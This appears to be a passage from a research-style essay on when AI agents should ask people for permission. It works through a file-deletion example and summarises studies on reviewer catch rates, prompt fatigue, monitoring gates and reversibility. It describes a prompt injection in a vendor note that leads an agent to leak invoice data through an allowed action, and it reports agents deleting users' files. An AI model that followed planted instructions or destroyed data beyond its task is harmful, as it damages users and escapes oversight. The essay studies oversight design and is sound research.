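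The noisily rational model covers this case if *U* is the value the action appears to have. Suppose a bad deletion looks exactly like a good one. At *b* = 20 she then approves both 62% of the time, so her catch rate is 0.38. Her approval rate for good deletions and her catch rate add up to 1, so her answer is worth nothing. If the harm is visible in half of the bad cases, her catch rate is 0.67 and her answer is worth 0.6. Higher stakes improve her answer only if she can see them, so raising the loss from 60 to 600 would not make her more careful in the other half.

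People can miss defects in an agent's work even when they have the means to investigate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which describes the agent as a coding agent, attributes the failures to generic checks. The number of defects participants found varied considerably between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same, so an agent can't treat a person's "I'm sure" as a sign that a particular answer is good.

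### An experiment on showing the consequence

If the trouble is that reviewers can't see what an action will do, a better permission prompt should raise the catch rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with volunteer reviewers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows what went into the file several steps earlier can tell that sending it breaks the user's rule.

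The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer ruled on 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's stated rules, for 960 decisions in all. The simplest interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, linked the earlier steps that mattered, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. It did not indicate whether that effect broke the rule.

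The last column of the table puts each group's rates into the running example.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time | Value at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.95 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.50 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.93 |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.28 |

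With the conventional prompt, volunteers approved 66 of the 120 requests that broke the rules, while the noisily rational formula always puts the chance of approving a harmful action below half. That result is close enough to half to be luck, but the volunteers' pass rate was higher than their catch rate under all four interfaces. Under the formula, the catch rate should be at least as high as the pass rate when the harm is at least as large as the benefit. The volunteers erred because they could not see or piece together what was wrong, not because they took less care when the stakes were small.

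Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% with the conventional prompt to 32.5% with the log. It is uncertain whether the ledger's rearrangement of those facts helps further. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under their statistical model, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For benign requests they estimate 1.7 points fewer approvals, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more. In the running example, each percentage point on the catch rate adds 0.06 to the value of an answer, so counting the catch rate alone, the ledger could add as much as 1.2 or subtract as much as 0.2.

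The ledger did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log. But it didn't reduce mistaken approvals where help was most needed, when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. The researchers suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey such a chain.

The study also assumed that the stated consequence was correct. In practice a monitoring program has to work out the consequence, and the person is never shown a violation that the program misses. In a separate test the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used without a person, as a gate that blocks whatever it flags or can't resolve, it cut the runs in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, but it also left four harmless tasks unfinished. That is a better catch rate than any group of volunteers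 achieved, though on different cases. The researchers propose leaving clear violations to the gate and sending people the requests it can't resolve.

Two features of the design probably helped the volunteers do better than reviewers would at work. Half of the requests were bad, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert, whereas a reviewer at work may rarely see a bad one and fall into the habit of approving. The volunteers also spent a session of about 20 minutes on this task alone. The analysis was exploratory, with no plan registered in advance.

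### Mistakes that the agent and the person share

The ledger's facts come from a recorder that logs what the agent did, never from the agent's account. Many reviewers have only that account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. If the agent mistakenly classes some files as unused, its summary will describe them that way, and a person who reads only the summary will agree, so her error will have the same cause as the agent's.

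In the running example, suppose this lowers her catch rate from 0.7 to 0.1 and leaves her pass rate at 0.95. Her answer then saves 0.1 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.6 on average and loses 0.45 by blocking good deletions. Its value drops from 3.75 to 0.15, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking the question. Her approval rate rises only from 88.5% to 94.5%, so someone watching the prompts would hardly notice the change.

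Because of shared errors, a reviewer's catch rate can also fall without any change in how she works. Suppose three quarters of the agent's bad deletions are obvious from the file names, and she catches 90% of those. The rest depend on something that neither she nor the agent can see, and she catches 10% of them. Her overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, as in the example. Then a new version of the agent spots all the obvious cases itself and stops proposing them. Of every hundred bad deletions, only the 25 hidden ones still reach her, so her catch rate falls to 0.1. The agent's belief that a deletion is right has risen from 0.9 to 900/925, or 0.973, and a no from her lowers it only to about 0.95. The agent would delete the files anyway, so her answer has no value. The formula should therefore use her catch rate for the mistakes the agent still makes after its own checks.

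She becomes useful again if she has information that the agent lacks. She may remember that a colleague runs a report from that folder every quarter, or she can open the files herself. An agent that can choose whom to ask should therefore prefer someone with separate access to the facts over someone who will read the same summary more carefully.

### How the question is put

The agent writes the question, so it has some influence on how good the answer will be. If it asks "Delete the unused files?", it assumes the files are unused when that is the uncertain part. Asking "Does anyone still need the files in this folder?" at least directs the person's attention to it.

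More than a decade ago, robotics researchers were testing how the wording of a robot's request for help affects the accuracy of the answers. Their robots asked whoever was nearby rather than trained supervisors. A robot can describe its surroundings, offer its best guess, state how uncertain it is or report its sensor readings. In two experiments, one on recognising shapes and one on working out where the robot was, the same combination of these details produced the most accurate answers. It did better than the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had expected to work best, which is a reason to test wordings rather than rely on instinct. In later work, a robot assembling furniture chose its words based on how a listener would interpret them, and people's help became faster and more accurate.

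A question can also mislead the person answering it. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When the interviewer was human, this false information lowered the accuracy of the witnesses' recall by 40 per cent. When a small robot read out the same script, the false information had no effect. It is hard to know which result applies to an agent's prompt, since an agent is neither a human interviewer nor a talking robot. But an agent that states its guess as a fact risks misleading the person, and a neutral question avoids that risk.

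More recently, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for software agents that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Under the criterion, such an interface lowers the query cost but does not change the value of information. It is still useful, as long as nobody treats the extra confidence as evidence that people catch more errors.

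### Estimating the rates with planted cases

An operator who wants to know a particular reviewer's catch rate can plant bad actions among the real ones and count how many she rejects. The agent has to hold the planted actions back whatever she answers, and she must not be able to recognise them. Suppose she rejects 14 out of 20. The raw rate is 0.7, but 20 cases is a small sample. If every catch rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the average after the test is

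(14 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 15/22 ≈ 0.68

and the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 0.48 and 0.85.

Although that range is wide, the agent needs only the average catch rate to value a single question. As long as a no would stop the deletion, the value of her answer in the running example is 6*d* − 0.45. This is linear in *d*, so the average value over all the plausible catch rates equals the value at the average catch rate, which is 3.64 here. The width of the range matters when the agent can ask more than once, because her early answers then also help the agent judge how far to trust the later ones.

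The same line shows how accurate the estimate has to be. At a query cost of 1, asking is worthwhile if her catch rate is above 0.24, and 14 catches in 20 leave no serious doubt that it is. At a query cost of 3, the rate has to be above 0.575. The average estimate is still above that, but there is about one chance in seven that the true rate isn't, so a few more planted cases might be worth adding.

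The starting assumption matters more when there is little data. With no test results, a uniform prior gives her an average pass rate and an average catch rate of 0.5 each. An agent that used those numbers would treat her answers as coin tosses and never ask her anything. Starting with rates measured on other people would be more sensible. If the operator starts from Yan's 60% and gives it the weight of ten earlier cases, 14 catches in 20 bring the estimate to (6 + 14)/(10 + 20), or 0.67.

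Operators can estimate the pass rate in the same way and with less effort, because good actions are plentiful and many are soon shown to be good. Planted bad actions are harder to design well. If they are cruder than the agent's real mistakes, they measure how well the person catches errors that the agent would have caught itself. If they are too frequent, they keep her more alert than usual. Yan's figures are also a reason to plant several kinds of action, even though each kind then gets fewer trials.

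### Robots with unreliable helpers

Robotics researchers faced the problem of fallible helpers before language-model agents existed, but their early methods avoided it. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes one line of planning methods that treated the human as an oracle, who gave the robot perfect information at a fixed penalty for asking. Later versions allowed for a person who wasn't always available, and then for one whose accuracy the robot had to learn.

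Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, included mistaken approvals in a simulated robot's model of its teacher. Twenty-two people taught the robot where to put a ball by pressing a single key to signal approval. The model included a 0.5% chance, at every half-second step, that the teacher would press the key by accident. In one trial the teacher did so three seconds in, and the robot picked up the wrong ball. As no further approvals followed, the robot assigned a steadily higher probability to the press having been an accident, and after 36 seconds it put the ball down. It learned the right arrangement in every trial.

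An agent that assumes a fixed error rate treats easy and hard questions alike. Cai and Mostofi addressed this problem in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016). Their robot had to find people in camera images and could ask a remote operator for help a limited number of times. They trained a neural network on online workers' answers to predict the chance that a human would succeed with each image. The robot used this prediction to decide whether to ask, move closer for a better view or rely on itself. An agent could do the same with permission prompts, asking only when a person is likely to see the problem.

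Burks and colleagues tested what happens when a drone is wrong about how accurate its helper is. In their simulations, the drone hunted a moving target over a square kilometre and could ask a person watching security cameras yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target was north of the farm. A helper who was right 90% of the time raised the capture rate from 63% to 82%. The researchers then varied both the helper's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, using 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% for each, and ran every combination 50 times.

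With a helper who had 50% accuracy, the drone caught the target no more often than it did alone. A helper with 30% accuracy was of some use, because the drone could reverse the answers. The formulas for the running example give the same pattern. If the pass and catch rates are both 0.5, the answer is worth 0. If both are 0.3, an agent that reverses the answers is in effect consulting somebody with rates of 0.7, whose answer is worth 1.5. But the agent has to know that the rates are 0.3. If it believes they are 0.7 and follows the answers as given, it does worse by 4.5 than if it had never asked.

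Such mistakes harmed the drone's performance much less. The accuracy it assumed had no clear effect on the capture rate, though it did slightly better when it underrated the helper. With 50 runs per combination, only large differences would have shown up. The drone could also keep searching with its own camera after a bad answer, whereas it may be impossible to recover a deleted file.

When the researchers replaced the simulated helper with 36 real people, more accurate participants tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation. Some answers that counted as errors in the accuracy score still helped the search. One participant placed the target inside an area where it wasn't, but this drew the drone in roughly the right direction, and it then found the target by asking follow-up questions. Another knowingly gave a false answer to get the drone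 away from a town where it kept circling.

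## What a question costs the person and the task

So far the query cost *c* has been a single number, usually 1. To compare it with real measurements, suppose that one unit in the running example is a minute of the person's time. A good deletion then saves her 10 minutes, a bad one makes her spend an hour restoring files, and her answer is worth 3.75 minutes. The agent should ask when the question takes less than 3.75 minutes of her time.

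### Four parts of the cost

The agent's question has to get the person's attention (notifying). She then has to read it and decide (answering), and afterwards return to what she was doing (switching back). The task may stand still until she replies (delay).

Answering is the easiest part of an interruption to time. When Hossain and colleagues tested four permission prompts, volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with the simplest and 39 with the slowest, so half a minute is a fair guess. Sending fewer prompts doesn't always save time. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut prompts per participant from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time participants spent, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower.

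Estimates of the time people need to return to a task after an interruption range from half a second to an hour. Psychologists usually measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and resuming the original task. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the added delay was about half a second. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people needed 2.1 seconds after a short interruption and 4.2 after a long one. Both experiments used short sequences of steps, whereas a programmer has far more to keep in mind. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security.

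*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reports that office workers in a field study took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work. They worked on about two other projects in between, so this is not the time it takes to refocus. The average covers only work that they resumed on the same day, about 82% of all interrupted work.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which 48 people answered emails as the personnel manager of a craft supply company while a "supervisor" interrupted with questions about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on those questions, participants took between 20 and 21 minutes to answer the emails with interruptions and nearly 23 without. When interrupted, they wrote slightly less and made no more errors, but they rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared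 with 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration and effort. Measuring only the time spent on the emails would therefore make the interruptions look beneficial.

Practice seems to help people recover from interruptions. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, participants who were interrupted more often made fewer mistakes in the order of steps on the interrupted tasks. Switching back to a task may therefore get easier as people get used to working with agents.

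In the running example, a query cost of 1 is reasonable if the prompt reaches the person between tasks. That allows half a minute for her to answer and another half-minute for noticing the prompt and for the delay. If the same prompt interrupts a bug fix and she needs 10 minutes to recover, the query cost is over 10. Even a perfect answer is worth only 6, so the agent should not interrupt her. It could hold the question until she next changes task. The office workers Mark observed stayed with one project for about ten and a half minutes before they switched or somebody interrupted them, so the wait would often be short.

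People may also take much longer to reply than to decide. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow software that coding agents proposed to existing projects. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for accepted fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. When an agent's default is to act, only a no changes what it does, and these figures suggest that a no may take longer to arrive. However, some of the late rejections were not people's answers, because Devin, one of the coding agents, closes its own proposals after a week without activity, often when nobody has replied.

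An agent that might ask a question takes up a person's time and attention even when it doesn't ask. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents at a large technology company. The users couldn't predict how long a run would take, and one said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of them often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, but this broke up their attention and made them lose track of the run. These burdens build up over the whole run, so an agent that counts only the burden of its questions will miss them.

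### One agent that can search, ask or work

How much a delay matters depends on what else the agent can do while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study an agent that lacks one fact it needs to finish a task. In their example, the agent is buying something for a manager who hasn't said how long delivery may take. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

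In each period, the agent can either search the records once or do one unit of other work, such as comparing the suppliers' full prices. It can also send the manager a question, which takes none of its own time. The manager is available only in some periods. If a search succeeds before she answers, the agent withdraws the question. Every period in which the task is unfinished adds a penalty, as does every search, every question sent and every answer given. A question withdrawn in time adds the penalty for notifying the manager but not the one for her answer.

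Take first an agent that has done everything else and needs only the missing fact. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact at all. Suppose they contain it with probability *r*, and that a search finds it, if it is there, with probability *s*. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*rs*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)ᵏ)

With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, this is 0.30 at the start, 0.21 after one failure, 0.04 after four and 0.02 after five.

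Wang and colleagues prove that this agent needs only two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. One tells it when to send the question. The other tells it when to stop searching while the question is waiting for an answer. With a question pending and the manager away, another search is worthwhile if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ chance that the manager is available) > cost of a search

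because a successful search saves the manager's answer and the expected wait for it. In their example an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is available half the time. A success then saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

How soon the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, the agent searches longer than it would if it had already asked and were waiting for a reply, because a successful search would still avoid the penalty.

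One might think that an agent with other work to get on with has less reason to interrupt anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, and the chance that they do is 0.5. Notifying, answering and each period of delay all cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. The expected total costs are then:

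| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

In the second row, the agent searches first, and that period costs 1.1. Half the time the search succeeds, and the agent needs one more period for its other work, which costs 1. Otherwise it sends the question and works while it waits, which costs 4 on average: 1 for notifying, 1 for the answer and 2 for the delay. The expected cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.6.

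Asking first has an immediate cost of 2, for the notification and the first period. Half the time, the manager answers during that period while the agent does its other work, and finishing the task adds 1. If she is away, the agent searches instead, and the rest of the task adds 2.1 on average. The expected cost is 2 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2.1) = 3.55.

An agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, but not while it searches its records. With these figures, having other work to do changes the best first move whenever the chance that the records contain the fact is between 0.42 and 0.525. At 0.5, it raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. The earlier advice that an agent should check its own records before it interrupts anyone holds only when checking takes almost no time.

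The freedom to withdraw a question can have the same effect. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Because it can keep searching after it asks, it asks first, which lowers the cost to 3.55. Neither result depends on allowing only one search and one unit of work. When the agent could search repeatedly, an extra unit of other work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried. A company that judges its agents by how seldom they ask could therefore prefer the worse ones.

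### Several agents that share one person

People who run several agents at once can have several questions waiting. Wang and colleagues show that if they score each task separately and answer the highest-scoring question first, no scoring rule gives the right order in every case. This includes rules that combine how urgent the task is with how likely the agent is to find the answer by itself.

Their counterexample has three tasks. The person is always available but answers only one question per period, and each agent can check with one search whether the records contain its answer.

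| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

If only questions A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.135. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each question alone can't rank them correctly in both.

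The order changes because C can only get its answer from the person. If she takes A first, B's search will probably fail, and C will have to wait behind both. If she takes B first, A's search will probably succeed in the meantime, which leaves her free for C.

An exact solution has to consider every combination of the tasks' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve only small problems exactly. They calculate the lowest possible cost of each task if it had a person to itself, and of each pair of tasks if they shared one. They then compare these to find how much sharing a person adds to each pair's cost. Suppose two agents are both stuck, delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the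 pair's cost.

The pairwise policy estimates the future cost of a larger set of tasks by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the searches, work and questions that minimize the sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

The policy did much better than that in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. That cost was 18% lower than with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than with searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order.

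Most of that saving comes from weighing searching, working and asking correctly, not from the prices. A policy that does this but treats each task as if it had its own person came within 1.24% of the optimum. Prices matter more when many agents compete for one person. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12.1% less than the policy that ignores sharing. The pairwise policy also needs reasonable estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. With wrong estimates, its average gap rose to at most 0.74%, but in the worst single case it cost 10% more than the optimum.

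Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on language-model agents that chose suppliers for a scripted manager. The agents made no mistakes in 640 choices, so any difference in cost came from coordination. Pairwise prices saved 11.2% on average when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. They saved 2.5% or less in the other three settings.

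The model assumes that every answer is correct. In the running example, the person approves 30% of bad deletions, so her reply would resolve less of the agent's uncertainty, and the agent might have reason to keep searching after it. The model also assumes that answering many questions doesn't change how reliable the person is.

### When questions make later answers worse

A person who has just answered forty prompts may read the next one less carefully. In the running example, each 0.01 drop in her catch rate lowers the value of every later answer by 0.06. Suppose the agent asks about a deletion when it is already 99% sure, so her reply cannot change what it does. If this question lowers her catch rate by 0.01 for the next 50 questions, it reduces the total value of those answers by 3, and she also spends a minute on it.

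On those terms, even a useful question may not be worth asking. The answer in the running example is worth 3.75 minutes, but asking would use up 4. If every question lowered her catch rate by 0.01 for the rest of the day, the rate would fall to 0.24 by the 47th question. Her answer would then be worth 0.99 minutes, just less than the minute it takes.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires in this way. The test used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action that reached a chosen threshold went to the reviewer. She judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, her capacity *C*. After that, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. After *n* reviews it is

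max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A high threshold for asking lets dangerous actions go ahead without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many questions that they become too tired to notice the dangerous actions.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
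| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and reviews all 125 actions, the share of dangerous actions she catches falls to 20% by the 65th action and stays there.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The percentages mean little outside the simulation because two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and the risk scores were poor at separating them from the safe ones. The simulation does show that if people tire at anything like this rate, sending them everything is less cautious than it appears.

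Anthropic found that people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing many permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the running example, with a pass rate of 0.97, answers from a person who catches 5% of bad deletions are worth only 0.03.

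A fall of 12 percentage points over 50 prompts suggests that each extra prompt lowers the catch rate by roughly a quarter of a point. If the person in the running example declined at that rate, a needless question would reduce the value of the next 50 answers by 0.72 instead of 3. But the testers started from a very low catch rate and lost about 70% of it. Someone who started at 0.7 and lost the same proportion would end at about 0.2, a fall of almost exactly 0.01 per prompt.

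Both estimates have limitations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the results in support of its own automatic checks, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

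### Reviewers of agent-written code

A longer record comes from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are much lower than those for permission prompts because many reviews only leave comments, without approving the change or asking for a new version. Between each person's first and last tenth of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%.

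Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after a run of good experiences. But the agents' code may also have improved, since their makers updated them during the period. The researchers could check code quality only indirectly.

The typical change did not get smaller, so the agents were probably not just proposing easier changes. Approval was also more closely related to how many agent changes a person had already reviewed than to the date, which should have mattered more if better code were the whole explanation. This evidence is limited, because reviewers gain experience as time passes and the two effects are hard to separate. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.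 But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not.

The reviewers may also have adapted sensibly. Someone who has seen an agent make a hundred sound changes has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and the more confident she is, the less she gains from inspecting it carefully. But Yu and colleagues point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and they argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. That seems too strict, since it can be reasonable to inspect a trusted agent less. Better code could also produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on.

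The study is thus good evidence that these reviewers approved more and wrote less, but weak evidence that they missed more defects. To find out whether their catch rate fell, someone would have to count the defects in the code they approved. Proposals did clearly wait longer for review. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may mean that the reviewers' queues were getting longer.

### When people switch the questions off

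Approval rates for permission prompts are also hard to interpret. The rate for Claude Code's prompts is 97%, up from 93% in an earlier figure from Anthropic, which could mean better proposals or less careful users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them.

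Clicking "don't ask again" can do more damage than a careless approval, because it also prevents later questions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of lost, damaged and leaked files, mostly from GitHub and dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of them, and the researchers say users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that make clear whether recovery was possible, 40% describe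 a loss that was at least partly permanent. People write such reports only when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

An agent that asks too much therefore risks losing the chance to ask at all, and the query cost should include that risk. In the running example, each question has a net value of 2.75, so if the person switches the prompts off, the agent loses 137.5 over the next 50 questions. If a needless question has a 1% chance of making her do so, that risk adds about 1.4 to the query cost, more than the minute she would spend answering adds.

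## Actions that can and cannot be undone

So far, the running example has assigned a loss of 60 to every wrong deletion, as if the files could never be recovered, but often they can be. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes during a job that only involved renumbering pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

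Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of the Swedish competition show *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the surviving raw footage. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reported that the premiere was on hold and that "hundreds of days" of work were gone. TV4, which had commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts can be true, since people control what an agent can access and whether the backups work.

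### Two numbers in place of "reversible"

Both agents deleted work that people needed, and the outcomes differed because of the backups. Even the television loss was partial, since the footage survived. A yes-or-no label such as "reversible" hides these differences, but two numbers can express them. Let *r* be the chance that someone notices a wrong action while there is still a way to undo it, and let *u* be what undoing it costs. The loss the agent should expect from a wrong action is then

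effective loss = (1 − *r*)*L* + *ru*

Suppose people notice nine in ten wrong deletions in time to restore the files, which reduces the loss to 5. The expected loss from a wrong deletion then falls from 60 to 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. At a belief of 0.9, deleting without asking is now worth 9 − 1.05 = 7.95. The person's answer is worth 0.1 × 0.7 × 10.5 − 0.45 = 0.285, down from 3.75. With a query cost of 1, the agent should therefore delete without asking.

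The table keeps *u* at 5 and varies *r*. The last column gives the asking band from the earlier formulas, with the effective loss in place of *L*.

| Chance *r* of noticing in time | Effective loss | Value of her answer at *p* = 0.9 | Asking band at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.75 | 0.69 to 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 1.83 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 21.5 | 1.06 | 0.47 to 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 0.285 | 0.33 to 0.81 |
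| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.23 to 0.63 |

At a belief of 0.9, the agent should ask if *r* is below about 0.71 and delete without asking if it is higher. If people notice 90% of wrong deletions but the backup fails one time in four, *r* is only 0.675. The effective loss is then about 22.9 and her answer is worth 1.15, so the agent should ask. Checking that a backup works may make many questions unnecessary.

The formula assumes that the errors she would catch at the prompt are no easier to notice afterwards than the rest. They may well be easier, because an error that is obvious beforehand is often obvious later. If somebody would notice every one of them in time anyway, asking saves only the restorations, at 5 each. That saving averages 0.35, less than the 0.45 the agent loses through her mistaken objections, so her answer is worth nothing. If she instead catches all the errors that would otherwise stay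 hidden, her answer is worth 0.45. Either way, her answer is worth less than the query cost of 1.

### Why an irreversible action may not deserve a question

At a belief of 0.6, deleting files that the agent can probably restore is worth 1.8, and the person's answer adds 2.64, so the agent should ask. If nobody can restore the files, deleting them is worth −18, and even a yes from her would raise the agent's belief only to 0.83, short of the 0.857 it needs. The agent should therefore drop that deletion without asking her. A rule of asking before anything irreversible and going ahead with the rest would be wrong in both cases.

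When a deletion can't be undone, the agent should ask over a higher and narrower range of confidence that the deletion is right, 0.69 to 0.965 instead of 0.33 to 0.81. The person's approval is unreliable, since she approves 30% of bad deletions. Her approval is still enough to justify a deletion the agent thought was probably wrong when a bad deletion means a loss of 10.5, but not when it means a loss of 60.

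The simple rule still does fairly well because agents mostly propose actions they are confident about. At beliefs between 0.81 and 0.965, the agent should ask about the irreversible deletion and go ahead with the reversible one. The rule goes wrong at lower beliefs, and the loss can be large. An agent that asks about the irreversible deletion at 0.6, and then does as she says, loses 1.5 on average through her mistaken approvals and another 1 by asking. At beliefs above 0.965, the criterion lets the agent delete the files permanently without asking. How safe this is depends on how accurate the agent's estimate of *p* is, and doubt about that estimate is the main argument for requiring a stop before every irreversible action.

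### Acting first and being corrected

A person who notices an error and objects gives the agent the same information it would have got by asking, only later. The agent can therefore compare asking first with acting and waiting for a correction.

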